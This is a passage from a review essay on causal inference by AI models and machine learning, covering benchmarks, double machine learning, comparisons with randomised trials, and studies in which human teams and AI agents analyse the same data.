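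The scores also go out of date quickly. On the harder exam of Leban and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 69% of the pass-or-fail tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 90%. On the related task of finding errors in policy evaluations, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models' detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly a year and a half. The low scores of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.1 are therefore weak evidence of how well the best agents perform at the end of 2026. The results for GPT-6 Astra are more relevant, but they come from simulations in which a story describes the causes.

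### Recovering the graph, and being allowed to experiment

Without such a story, an agent might try to recover the graph from the data. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* offers a mathematical reason why language models are bad at this. A model that has learned from examples tends to score similar inputs similarly. If two candidate answers differ by a small amount δ in the model's internal representation, their scores can differ by at most

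Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the learned weights and κ limits the size of the representation. As the number of variables *d* grows, descriptions of different graphs overlap more, and δ shrinks like 1/d². The largest possible gap in scores then shrinks like 1/d, so it is about a quarter as large with 24 variables as with 6.

The proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal representations, and it doesn't cover an agent that runs a causal discovery algorithm in code. A more basic problem is that the paper's example contrasts X → Y → Z with X ← Y → Z. These graphs are observationally equivalent, like the three graphs for exercise and mood, so no method could separate them from the data alone.

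The paper's remedy is to have a language model propose several graphs and then answer simple questions, such as whether Z would change if someone changed X. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. With 16 candidates and answers that are right 90% of the time, the paper's formula gives at least an 84% probability of finding the correct graph after two rounds. This method produced the 75% accuracy on colliders mentioned earlier. However, the "interventions" were questions to a language model, not experiments that changed X, so the answers are only as good as the model's knowledge of the subject. On the paper's larger test, with up to 24 variables, the correct answer was always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

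A model that has only memorised the literature could still help scientists. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones. Such a model could fill in the familiar part of the causal graph, leaving the scientist less to work out.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run experiments, though on simulated systems. In the main task, the output of a greenhouse, hospital ward or other system has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. Each system has about 25 controls with realistic names but randomly assigned effects, so knowing about greenhouses, for example, is little help. To pass, the agent must recover at least 90% of the benefit of the best known fix and explain the causes correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43%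 of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

The strongest agents usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. When a problem had two independent causes that both needed fixing, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix only 6% of the time. Agents did much better when the question told them what to compare. On a separate set of causal questions and decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% when it could collect data, run experiments and analyse the results in stages, compared with 49% by guessing on a somewhat larger set of questions.

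### Proposing new studies

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with a human researcher. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose causal studies of American politics. Their test, SnyderBench, compares the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, who was Hall's adviser. The graders were AI models and PhD candidates in American politics, and Hall and Myers chose candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. Graders saw a model's proposal and a condensed Snyder paper without knowing which was which, then judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

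GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. From January 2026, almost all new models beat Snyder on design, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control assign the treatment almost at random. The newest scores come from the Chinese news site DoNews, where *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design. On the importance of the question, only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons.

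This is the best evidence so far that models can match experts at choosing a design, but the comparison favours the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become stricter about causal claims. The models also saw summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples. Most importantly, they only had to write proposals, which can rely on records that turn out to be missing or an instrument that turns out to be weak, whereas a published study has to work with data that exist. Nobody carried out the proposed studies to see whether they gave correct answers.

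The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. There may have been no common standard for the models to meet. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human came up with it, but the graders did not know who had written which proposal.

### Reasoning from theory

Felin and Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that this kind of work would remain human. They say language models mostly imitate because they predict from past data, while people start from a theory of how something works and run experiments that create new data. As one sign of the difference, they note that a child hears roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a language model of early 2024 had trained on about 13 trillion. They call a belief that goes beyond existing data or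 contradicts it a "data-belief asymmetry". Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900, the record of failed machines suggested that people would not fly soon, but the Wright brothers believed otherwise, worked on lift and steering as separate problems, and tested wings in a wind tunnel.

Felin and Holweg are right that causal conclusions need more than data, but SnyderBench suggests that recent models can often find a design with suitable assumptions. The models may be recombining designs from published papers, as human researchers often do.

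The experiments of Chen and colleagues are a more direct test of the claim about contradicting the data. In some of the simulated systems, confounding made it look as if the agent should move a control one way when it had to move it the other. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of these systems, Sol in 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%. These rates are close to the models' averages over all the systems, which were about 53%, 44% and 37%, so misleading data did not seem to be a special obstacle. The agents found the fixes by running experiments, which Felin and Holweg present as a strength of human reasoning. None of the tests here measures whether an agent can hold on to a belief for years while experiments fail, as inventors sometimes do.

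Willingness to believe something against the data helped the Wright brothers, but it can also mislead. Students in the causal-illusion experiments believed a drug worked despite the data, and inventors of perpetual-motion machines had theories that were wrong. Felin and Holweg propose testing the theory by experiment, which an analyst of old records can't do.

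## Estimating effects, checked against randomised trials

After choosing a study design and a list of confounders, an analyst still has to estimate the effect. Machine learning should help most at this step, because the work is largely prediction. Researchers can also check the estimate if a randomised trial has already measured the effect of the same treatment.

### Too many covariates for a hand-built model

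Suppose a city wants to know whether a job-training course raises earnings. It has records on people who took the course and people who did not, including their age, schooling, past jobs and neighbourhood. Statisticians call these characteristics covariates. The simplest regression assumes that a given change in a covariate always changes predicted earnings by the same amount, so an extra year of age matters as much at 25 as at 60, and as much for a nurse as for a roofer.

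An analyst who doubts this can add terms, such as age squared or age multiplied by years of schooling. Ten covariates can be paired in 45 ways, but 400 can be paired in 79,800. Nobody can judge that many terms one at a time, and ordinary regression can't estimate more terms than there are people in the data. If the analyst leaves out a term that matters, some confounding stays in the estimate even though the confounder is in the data.

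Past earnings are a good example. Suppose one person has earned $20,000 a year for a decade, while another earned $60,000 a year until a layoff and then $20,000 last year. The second person's earnings would probably have recovered without training. If people often enrol after losing a good job, a model that handles past earnings too crudely will count their recovery as an effect of the training.

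Gradient-boosted trees, a widely used machine learning method, can find such patterns without anyone listing them. The method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. But a model that predicts earnings well may still estimate the course's effect poorly. It can omit a covariate that barely predicts earnings but strongly predicts who enrols, which leaves confounding in the estimate.

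### Double machine learning step by step

Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, deals with this by predicting the treatment as well as the outcome. Write D for the treatment (1 if a person took the course, 0 if not), Y for the outcome and X for all the covariates. In the simplest version, the treatment adds the same amount θ to everyone's outcome, and the covariates affect the outcome through some unknown function g:

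Y = θD + g(X) + noise

The analyst then follows these steps:

1. Split the people at random into, say, five groups.
2. Set one group aside. On the other four, train one model to predict the outcome from the covariates, ℓ̂(X), and another to predict the treatment from the covariates, m̂(X).
3. Use both models on the group set aside, and subtract each prediction from the real value. This leaves Y − ℓ̂, the part of the outcome that the covariates did not predict, and D − m̂, the same for the treatment.
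4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside in turn.
5. Relate what is left of the outcome to what is left of the treatment:

θ̂ = Σ(D − m̂)(Y − ℓ̂) / Σ(D − m̂)²

To see why this works, average the first equation over people with the same covariates. Their average outcome is ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X), where m(X) is the share of them who had the treatment. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

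Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + noise

The unknown function g has dropped out, and θ is the slope of a straight line through what remains.

The kidney stone data from the first section is a small test case. Stone size is the only covariate, so each prediction is just the average for patients with stones of that size. Of the patients with small stones, 24% had treatment A and 88% had a successful operation. A patient with a small stone whose treatment A succeeded has leftovers of 0.76 for the treatment and 0.12 for the outcome. Putting all 700 patients into the formula gives A a lead of 5.4 percentage points. Weighting by stone size, as in the first section, also gives 5.4 points. The two methods can differ when the effect varies between groups, because double machine learning gives more weight to groups in which the treatment was harder to predict.

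The split into groups guards against overfitting. A flexible model can memorise the people it was trained on. If it memorised everyone, both predictions would have no error, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Predicting for people the model wasn't trained on avoids this problem.

Predicting both the treatment and the outcome makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either model. The bias from imperfect predictions depends on the product of the two models' errors and on the square of the treatment model's error. If both errors shrink to a tenth of their size, this bias shrinks to about a hundredth. It would generally shrink only to a tenth with a method that models only the outcome.

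The method assumes that the covariates include every confounder. If motivated people are more likely to enrol and also earn more, and nobody recorded motivation, neither model can predict the part of enrolment or earnings that comes from it. That part stays in both leftovers, and the formula treats it as an effect of the course. The analyst also has to choose the covariates. If they include a mediator or a collider, the software will adjust for it and give a wrong answer.

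*Causal Machine Learning for Policy Evaluation* (Mendez, 2026) simulates a training programme into which caseworkers steer the neediest people. A simple comparison gives a benefit of 5.1 months, and double machine learning gives 5.52, close to the true 5.63. But whoever writes a simulation decides what the confounders are and whether the data include them. Nobody knows either of these for a real programme, so the best check is a randomised trial.

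### LaLonde's test

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known check of this kind in 1986. A randomised trial had already measured the effect of a US job-training programme, and LaLonde tested whether the best methods of the time for observational data could reproduce its result (Imbens and Xu, 2025). He kept the trial's trainees but replaced its control group with people from national surveys, then adjusted for the differences between the two groups, as an analyst without a trial would have done.

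The adjusted estimates often missed the trial's result. LaLonde concluded that such evaluations "may contain large and unknown biases" (quoted in an earlier draft by Imbens and Xu). A year before, LaLonde's thesis advisers, Orley Ashenfelter and David Card, had argued that randomised trials were necessary.

These findings helped make trials the standard for evaluating social programmes. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which rates evidence on education, gives its "strong" rating only to randomised trials. But trials are expensive, and fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States have ever had one.

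LaLonde's result also didn't show why the methods had failed. Important confounders might have been missing, or the surveys might have been too small to adjust properly for the ones they recorded. The main survey sample in this literature had 15,992 adults. If one adult in 100,000 shares a trainee's age, neighbourhood type and work history, a sample of that size probably contains nobody comparable.

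### Tax records on 327 million adults

In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more data. They linked the records of 105,216 people in job-training and employment programmes to anonymised US tax records. The tax data cover everyone who was an adult at some point between 1999 and 2025, about 327 million people, so a trainee whose characteristics occur once in 100,000 adults has more than 3,000 possible matches.

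Chetty and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on people who had not taken part in a programme, to predict later earnings from earlier work history, industry, demographic information and neighbourhood. The model then predicted what each participant would have earned without the programme, a figure they call a "digital twin". A second model predicted who would enrol. They combined the two models in a version of double machine learning, a method that in general corrects the predicted earnings using the first model's errors on similar people who did not enrol.

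They compared the results with 37 randomised trials that ran between 2000 and 2019 and covered 24 programmes. Some programmes trained people for jobs in a particular industry, some tried to move people from welfare into work, and others provided temporary jobs or subsidised wages.

Chetty and colleagues measured error with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the estimates and the true effects. It gives large errors extra weight. Trials have an RMSE too, because chance can put more of the employable people in one group. The machine learning estimates had an RMSE comparable to that of the trials and 60% lower than that of the older estimators, which used simpler models with a fixed form.

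The larger dataset helped because it recorded more about each person and included enough similar people for a flexible model to use that information. Both reduce bias from recorded confounders, but not from unrecorded ones.

### Measuring the bias that remains

Chetty and colleagues assume that unrecorded factors such as motivation may still bias their estimates, and they use the trials to find out how large the remaining errors usually are. This may be the most useful idea in the paper, because it gives a realistic margin of error for programmes without a trial.

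For each trial, the gap between the two estimates has three parts:

gap = bias + chance error in the observational estimate − chance error in the trial

Standard formulas give the likely size of both chance errors. If the three parts are independent, their variances add up, so subtracting the two known variances from the variance of the gaps leaves the variance of the bias. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the gaps across many programmes have a standard deviation of $1,000, the trials have a standard error of $800, and the observational estimates have one of $100. The standard deviation of the bias is then

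√(1,000² − 800² − 100²) ≈ $592

Suppose a new programme has no trial, and the observational estimate is a gain of $2,000. An analyst who assumed no hidden confounding would report a 95% interval from about $1,800 to $2,200. If the bias averages zero across programmes, an analyst who allowed for its usual size would report about $800 to $3,200. The wider interval still supports the conclusion that the programme works, and it is much more likely to contain the true effect.

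This resembles testing a method on treatments known to do nothing, except that the comparison programmes have real effects and the researchers measure the errors against trials. The approach works only if the new programme is like the ones in the trials. Programmes that agree to a trial may be better run than others, and people may enrol in them for different reasons. If a new programme attracts unusually ambitious people, the bias in its estimate could be larger than any measured against the 37 trials. With only 37 trials, the estimated standard deviation of the bias would also typically be off by about 12%, even if every gap were free of chance error.

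Chetty and colleagues then applied the method to places and years without trials. The effect on earnings varied a lot between locations and over time, even within one programme. The programmes that raised earnings most placed more people in the industry they had trained for, and the gains lasted after people left their first job. Few trials are large enough to detect such differences. Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in the methods working.

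The study is strong evidence for machine learning as a tool, but not for AI reasoners. People chose the programmes, outcome, covariates and comparison group, and thought of using the trials to measure bias. They used machine learning only to predict earnings and enrolment.

### Emulating drug trials with insurance records

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports a similar comparison in medicine, called RCT-DUPLICATE. The researchers tried to copy 32 drug trials using US insurance claims, which record diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. They applied each trial's eligibility rules, compared patients starting one drug with patients starting another, and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. They registered every plan before looking at the results.

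Such adjustment can bring an estimate much closer to a trial's result, as it did for LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug. The trial found a hazard ratio of 0.87, meaning that patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths at a 13% lower rate. In the insurance data, the unadjusted hazard ratio was 0.57, which would make the drug look about three times as protective. After matching, it was 0.82.

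Wang and Schneeweiss measured agreement in several ways. After seeing the results, they grouped the trials by how closely the insurance data could reproduce each trial's design.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closer copies | 16 looser copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
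| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The 75% figure for statistical significance is based on a lenient count. It includes 19% of pairs in which the database study met the trial's standard for showing that a drug was no worse than another, but might also have suggested that it was better. Removing one or two unusual trials moved the correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The researchers also chose trials that looked feasible to copy, so these results come from favourable conditions.

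For 30 of the trials, the researchers could have known the results in advance. For the other two, they finished the database study before the trial's results were public, and both predictions agreed with the trial results on all three yes-or-no measures. One of these two trials was an easy test, because its interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79 and almost any plausible estimate would have agreed with it.

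### Why some results did not match

Hidden confounding probably explains some of the mismatches. In SAVOR-TIMI, another trial of a diabetes drug, the drug made no difference to cardiovascular events compared with a placebo (a hazard ratio of 1.00). Insurance claims don't include placebos, so the researchers compared the drug with an older, much cheaper one and got a hazard ratio of 0.81. Patients on the newer drug were probably wealthier, and insurance claims record income and social position poorly.

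Other mismatches arose because the trial and the database study measured different effects. IMPACT, a trial in patients with chronic lung disease, found that the treatment reduced flare-ups, with a hazard ratio of 0.85. The database study found a hazard ratio of 1.13, which is significant in the opposite direction. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medication when they joined, which may itself have caused flare-ups in the comparison group. Patients in ordinary care do not stop their medication this way.

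Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for such causes across 29 of the pairs. Three differences in design accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: some treatments began in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; some trials required patients to stop an existing medication when they joined; and some drugs took a long time to work, but patients in ordinary care often stopped taking them too soon. On a scale where 1 means no disagreement beyond chance, adjusting for these differences reduced the disagreement from 1.90 to 1.003.

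Heyard and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They tried all 1,024 combinations of ten possible explanations on only 29 pairs, so one could fit well by chance. To reduce this risk, they tested each combination on pairs left out of the fit and chose a simple one. Other trials would have to confirm the result.

A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. It collected 106 pairs of trials and observational studies designed to copy them, drawn from 49 studies including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs with closer copies. The observational estimates were not systematically higher or lower than the trial estimates, but individual pairs could differ considerably.

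The RCT-DUPLICATE results show the same pattern, and they can be used to calculate a rough margin of error like the one Chetty and colleagues calculate. On the logarithmic scale, the average difference between the trial and database hazard ratios was 0.01, and about 95% of the differences fell between −0.38 and 0.39. A database hazard ratio of 0.80 would therefore be compatible with a trial result from about 0.55 to 1.18. Part of that range is chance error in the trials, so the range overstates the bias. Even so, a reader who sees only the database study's own interval will usually be too confident.

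### Contests with known answers

Trials are scarce and their results include chance error, so statisticians also compare methods on simulated data, where they know the exact effect. The best-known contests of this kind are those run for the Atlantic (now American) Causal Inference Conference, or ACIC. The 2016 contest used 58 real covariates for 4,802 people, and the organisers simulated each person's treatment and outcome.

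That contest compared automated programs with analyses that people built by hand (Vincent Dorie, Jennifer Hill and colleagues, *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, 2019). The most consistent finding was that methods that modelled the outcome flexibly did better. The automated programs were statistical methods that people had written, not AI reasoners.

### Evolving an estimator

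Language models can now write programs that estimate effects. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) had them improve such programs by trial and error, and compared the results with 58 human submissions to the ACIC 2022 contest. The contest data described medical practices over several years. The task was to estimate how a policy had changed average spending per patient in the practices that adopted it, and to give a 90% interval around the estimate.

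The search used 150 of the contest's simulated datasets, 30 for developing the programs and 120 for the final test. It began with a simple program that a language model had written in one attempt, and then repeated a loop up to 100 times:

1. Pick a program from an archive, along with a few others that scored well or worked differently.
2. Show a language model their code and scores, and ask it for a complete rewrite.
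3. Run the new program on about a tenth of the development datasets, and discard it if it fails.
4. Otherwise score it on all 30 and add it to the archive, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the best scores.

GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote most of the programs, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about a fifth. At the end, each run's best program was applied once to the 120 test datasets.

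The first measure of success was the RMSE, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. The second was coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true effect, which should be 90%. The score during the search combined the two:

score = 1 / (1 + log(1 + RMSE) + λ × log(1 + |coverage − 0.9| / 0.9))

Here λ sets how much coverage matters compared with accuracy. The table gives the results on the test datasets.

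| | RMSE | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first attempt | 33.1 | 40% |
| Median human submission | 23.2 | 57% |
| Median of 12 evolved programs | 18.8 | 84% |

Eight of the twelve evolved programs had a lower RMSE than the median human submission. The best program had an RMSE of 14.4, lower than 51 of the 58 human submissions. The difference in coverage is more striking, because the typical human submission's 90% intervals missed the true effect more than 40% of the time.

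The two best evolved programs were also on the Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if no competitor has both a lower RMSE and coverage closer to 90%, so it can be there without having the lowest RMSE. Up to seven human submissions had an RMSE at least as low as the best evolved program's.

The programs improved in ways that a statistician would recognise. In one run, the search began with a plain difference-in-differences estimate, then added adjustments for spending before the policy and for existing trends, and a better way to calculate uncertainty when data from the same practice are related. The RMSE fell from 33.1 to 15.2. The three language models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so a repeat with current models might do better.

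The language models did beat most human entrants at estimation, but the conditions favoured them. The search could use each program's error against the true effects in the 30 development datasets, whereas entrants in such contests normally work without the answers. The test datasets came from the same simulation, so a program that had adapted to its quirks would keep that advantage. The prompt also stated the quantity to estimate and said that practices had been assigned to the policy at random, so the models did not have to decide how to deal with confounding from a description of the policy.

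### When nobody knows the true effect

A hospital that wants to estimate a drug's effect has no true answers to score programs against. Wang, Zhao and Chen therefore tried proxy scores, which compare a program's estimates with those of a standard method that uses only the observed data. That method predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment, then corrects the predictions using the real outcome and the estimated chance of treatment. They tested the scores on four sets of simulated data: ACIC 2022, ACIC 2016, and two that used real covariates, one from the infant home-visit study and one from LaLonde's job-training data.

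| Data | Best standard method | Best program, scored on true effects | Best program, scored by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits to infants | 2.41 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| LaLonde's job training | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| ACIC 2016 | 1.28 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| ACIC 2022 | 23.4 | 14.4 | 16.9 |

Lower values are better. The first three rows give the typical error in each person's effect, and the last gives the error in the overall effect. Proxy scoring worked well for the infants and for ACIC 2022, where the proxy-guided programs were somewhat more accurate on average than those scored on the true effects. It helped less with the LaLonde data, where none of the proxy-guided programs estimated the average effect better than a simple comparison of groups. On ACIC 2016, every proxy-guided program did worse than the best standard method. The correlation between proxy and true scores was only 0.50 there,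 compared with 0.97 for the infants.

An analyst with real data could not tell which of these cases applied, because computing that correlation requires the true effects. Hidden confounding would make this worse, because the proxy is estimated from the recorded covariates. A missing confounder would bias the proxy, and the search would then favour programs that reproduce the bias.

Randomised trials could provide better scores. For example, a search could reward programs for matching the trials that Chetty and colleagues used, then test them on trials not used in the search. But a search that tries a hundred programs against a few dozen noisy trial results could easily find one that matches by luck, so this approach would probably need many more trials than anyone has collected for job training.

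## Human teams and AI agents analysing the same data

A contest between estimators tests only one step of an analysis. To compare people with AI agents on the whole analysis, researchers give both the same question and data and let them make every decision, from which rows to keep to what to conclude. Social scientists had already run these "many-analysts" studies with human teams, so other researchers could give agents the same tasks and compare the answers.

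### What scatter between teams reveals

In a well-known many-analysts study, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*.

The teams all had the same matches and players, so luck in the sample can't explain why they disagreed. A team's estimate is

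estimate = true effect + shared error + the team's own deviation

The shared error includes chance variation in the sample and any bias that affects every team, such as a confounder that nobody recorded. Each team's own deviation comes from its choices and mistakes. The scatter among the teams' estimates measures only these deviations, not how far the whole group is from the truth.

Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses on the same futures market data. The estimates varied between teams about as much as the standard error within a single team's analysis, and Menkveld's group called this variation the nonstandard error. A reader of one team's paper sees only the standard error. If the two errors are equal and independent, a 95% interval that includes both would be about 40% wider than the published one (a factor of √2).

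Some estimates differ because teams answer different questions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents study trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this spread came from whether agents counted volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. When a fund's price rises, the value traded can grow much faster than the number of shares traded, so both groups could be right.

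### Seventy-three teams on immigration

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used surveys from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and estimated 1,253 regression models. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, describe the results as ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

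The conclusions varied less than that range suggests. Only 8 of 72 teams declared the hypothesis supported, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of AI agents doing the same task. But the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. They could choose between two measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration might well affect support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers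 have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not tried to find the best test, or to decide which teams had tested causality successfully. Given Engzell's objection, the scatter in the results shows how much answers to a loosely worded question can vary, but not how often analysts make mistakes.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, tested whether researchers' views on immigration policy had affected their results. They used answers that 158 researchers in 71 teams had given the organisers before the teams started. Teams in favour of immigration estimated that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams against it estimated more negative ones. Teams with strong views in either direction also used methods that other participants rated lower.

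This finding may not hold up. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but found that the association depended on a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. Those points contradicted the claim that ideology matters. The study also had few opponents of immigration to compare, since Borjas and Breznau write in City Journal that fewer than one in ten participants wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones.

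### The DACA tasks and the AI judges

The second human baseline concerns DACA, a US programme that gives some immigrants who came to the country illegally as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues had 146 teams estimate how eligibility for it affected full-time work. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells assessment software, describes the three tasks. In the first, teams had almost complete freedom. In the second, they had to use a prescribed study design but still made many other choices. In the third, they also received a dataset that the organisers had already cleaned, and worked within a tightly specified framework. If the teams' estimates vary less in the second task than in the first, the choice of design probably caused part of the variation, and a further drop in the third task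 would probably be due in part to data preparation.

Serafin Grundl, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, gave the same three tasks to two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex with two different models and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes the main results. The agents' median estimates were generally similar to the human median. Estimates from different runs of the same model varied substantially, and RM Compare reports that they sometimes even differed in sign, but the human estimates had wider tails.

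Grundl then had three AI models compare the submissions. Each reviewer model wrote reports on the same 300 groups of four, made up of one human submission and one from each agent. All three produced the same average ranking:

1. Codex with GPT-5.4
2. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex
3. Claude Code with Opus 4.6
4. Human researchers

Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, had also produced submissions. Opus 4.6 ranked both OpenAI agents above itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no submission, gave the same order, so the ranking does not simply reflect reviewers favouring their own work. A general preference for AI-written work could still explain why people came last. Language models learn from similar text and may favour the same kind of report, so the three reviewers' judgements are not independent. Hall and Myers used PhD candidates as well as models to grade research proposals. Grundl could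 test for a shared preference by asking economists to rank some of the same groups, with every report in the same format and no indication of who wrote it.

The reviewers also could not check which estimates were right, because nobody knows DACA's true effect on full-time work. They could judge only the code and the write-ups, which can be good even when the conclusion is wrong. In the kidney stone example, an analyst can do every calculation correctly and still recommend the worse treatment.

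The wider tails of the human estimates are perhaps better evidence for the agents than the ranking is, because an estimate far from all the others is more likely to come from a mistake than from an insight. Marginal Revolution remarks that one could read the result as showing that the AIs hallucinate less than the economists. RM Compare takes the opposite view, that tails leave room for a correct outlier to challenge a mistaken consensus. This can happen, but a reader needs some other way to tell the correct outlier from the many wrong ones.

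### Agents on the immigration question

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration task to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs with no memory of earlier ones and no human help. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and stated a conclusion. The human comparison group was a random sample of 20 of the 73 teams. The percentages in the table weight each team or run equally.

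| | 20 human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| 95% interval includes zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Most estimates in all three groups showed no clear effect. In two of Claude Code's runs and three of Codex's, the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, a rate close to that of the human teams. For attitudes to jobs, unemployment and income differences, the agents' estimates did not differ detectably from the human ones. Both agents' estimates did differ from the human ones for an overall index of support for social policy, apparently because the agents built the index from a more uniform set of survey questions.

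The agents could search the web freely, and the human results had been public since 2022. An agent that read those results might have adjusted its own towards them, so the similarity between the agents' and humans' results is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it would have been if the agents had worked offline.

### How varied the agents' methods are

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the AI agents did not produce the uniform analyses that many researchers worry about, because Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. This is true of the number of analyses, but another of their measures gives a different result for Codex.

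They recorded 174 yes-or-no decisions for every model, such as whether it included a certain country or used a certain estimator. To compare two models, they divided the number of decisions marked yes for both by the number marked yes for at least one. If two models each had 20 decisions marked yes and 15 of these were the same, the similarity would be 15/25 = 0.6. The median similarity was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs of Claude Code models, but 0.70 for pairs of Codex models. Codex ran about as many analyses as people did, but its analyses were much more alike.

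Even Claude Code varied less than people on some important choices. Half of its runs used the 13 countries from an earlier study of the question, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Only 10% included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the teams. Its standard analysis included both the existing number of immigrants and the flow of new ones in the same regression, whereas none of the 342 human models used both as main variables. This may be reasonable, but it changes what the coefficients mean, since each describes the effect of one measure with the other held fixed.

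Two finance studies found that AI agents analysed data in fewer ways than people did. In *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026), GPT-5.2 completed 158 runs of the task given to the 164 human finance teams. The middle 80% of its estimates covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of the teams' estimates for five of the six hypotheses. For the change in clients' share of trading volume, the model's range was 0.1 percentage points a year and the human range was 3.7. GPT-5.2 mostly used one method to estimate trends, while people used several. A fair number of human teams removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of the trading day, but GPT-5.2 rarely did.

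Some of this difference may come from the setup. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 received only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers. It received error messages if the code failed, but an analyst who can't look at the data has less reason to suspect outliers.

AI agents' estimates do not always vary less than those of human teams. The sixth hypothesis concerned growth in the share of client trades made as market orders, which buy or sell immediately at the going price. The middle 80% of human estimates spanned 2.5 percentage points a year, while the model's spanned 120. About one run in ten estimated growth of 120% a year or more, but a share can't keep more than doubling every year because it can't exceed 100%.

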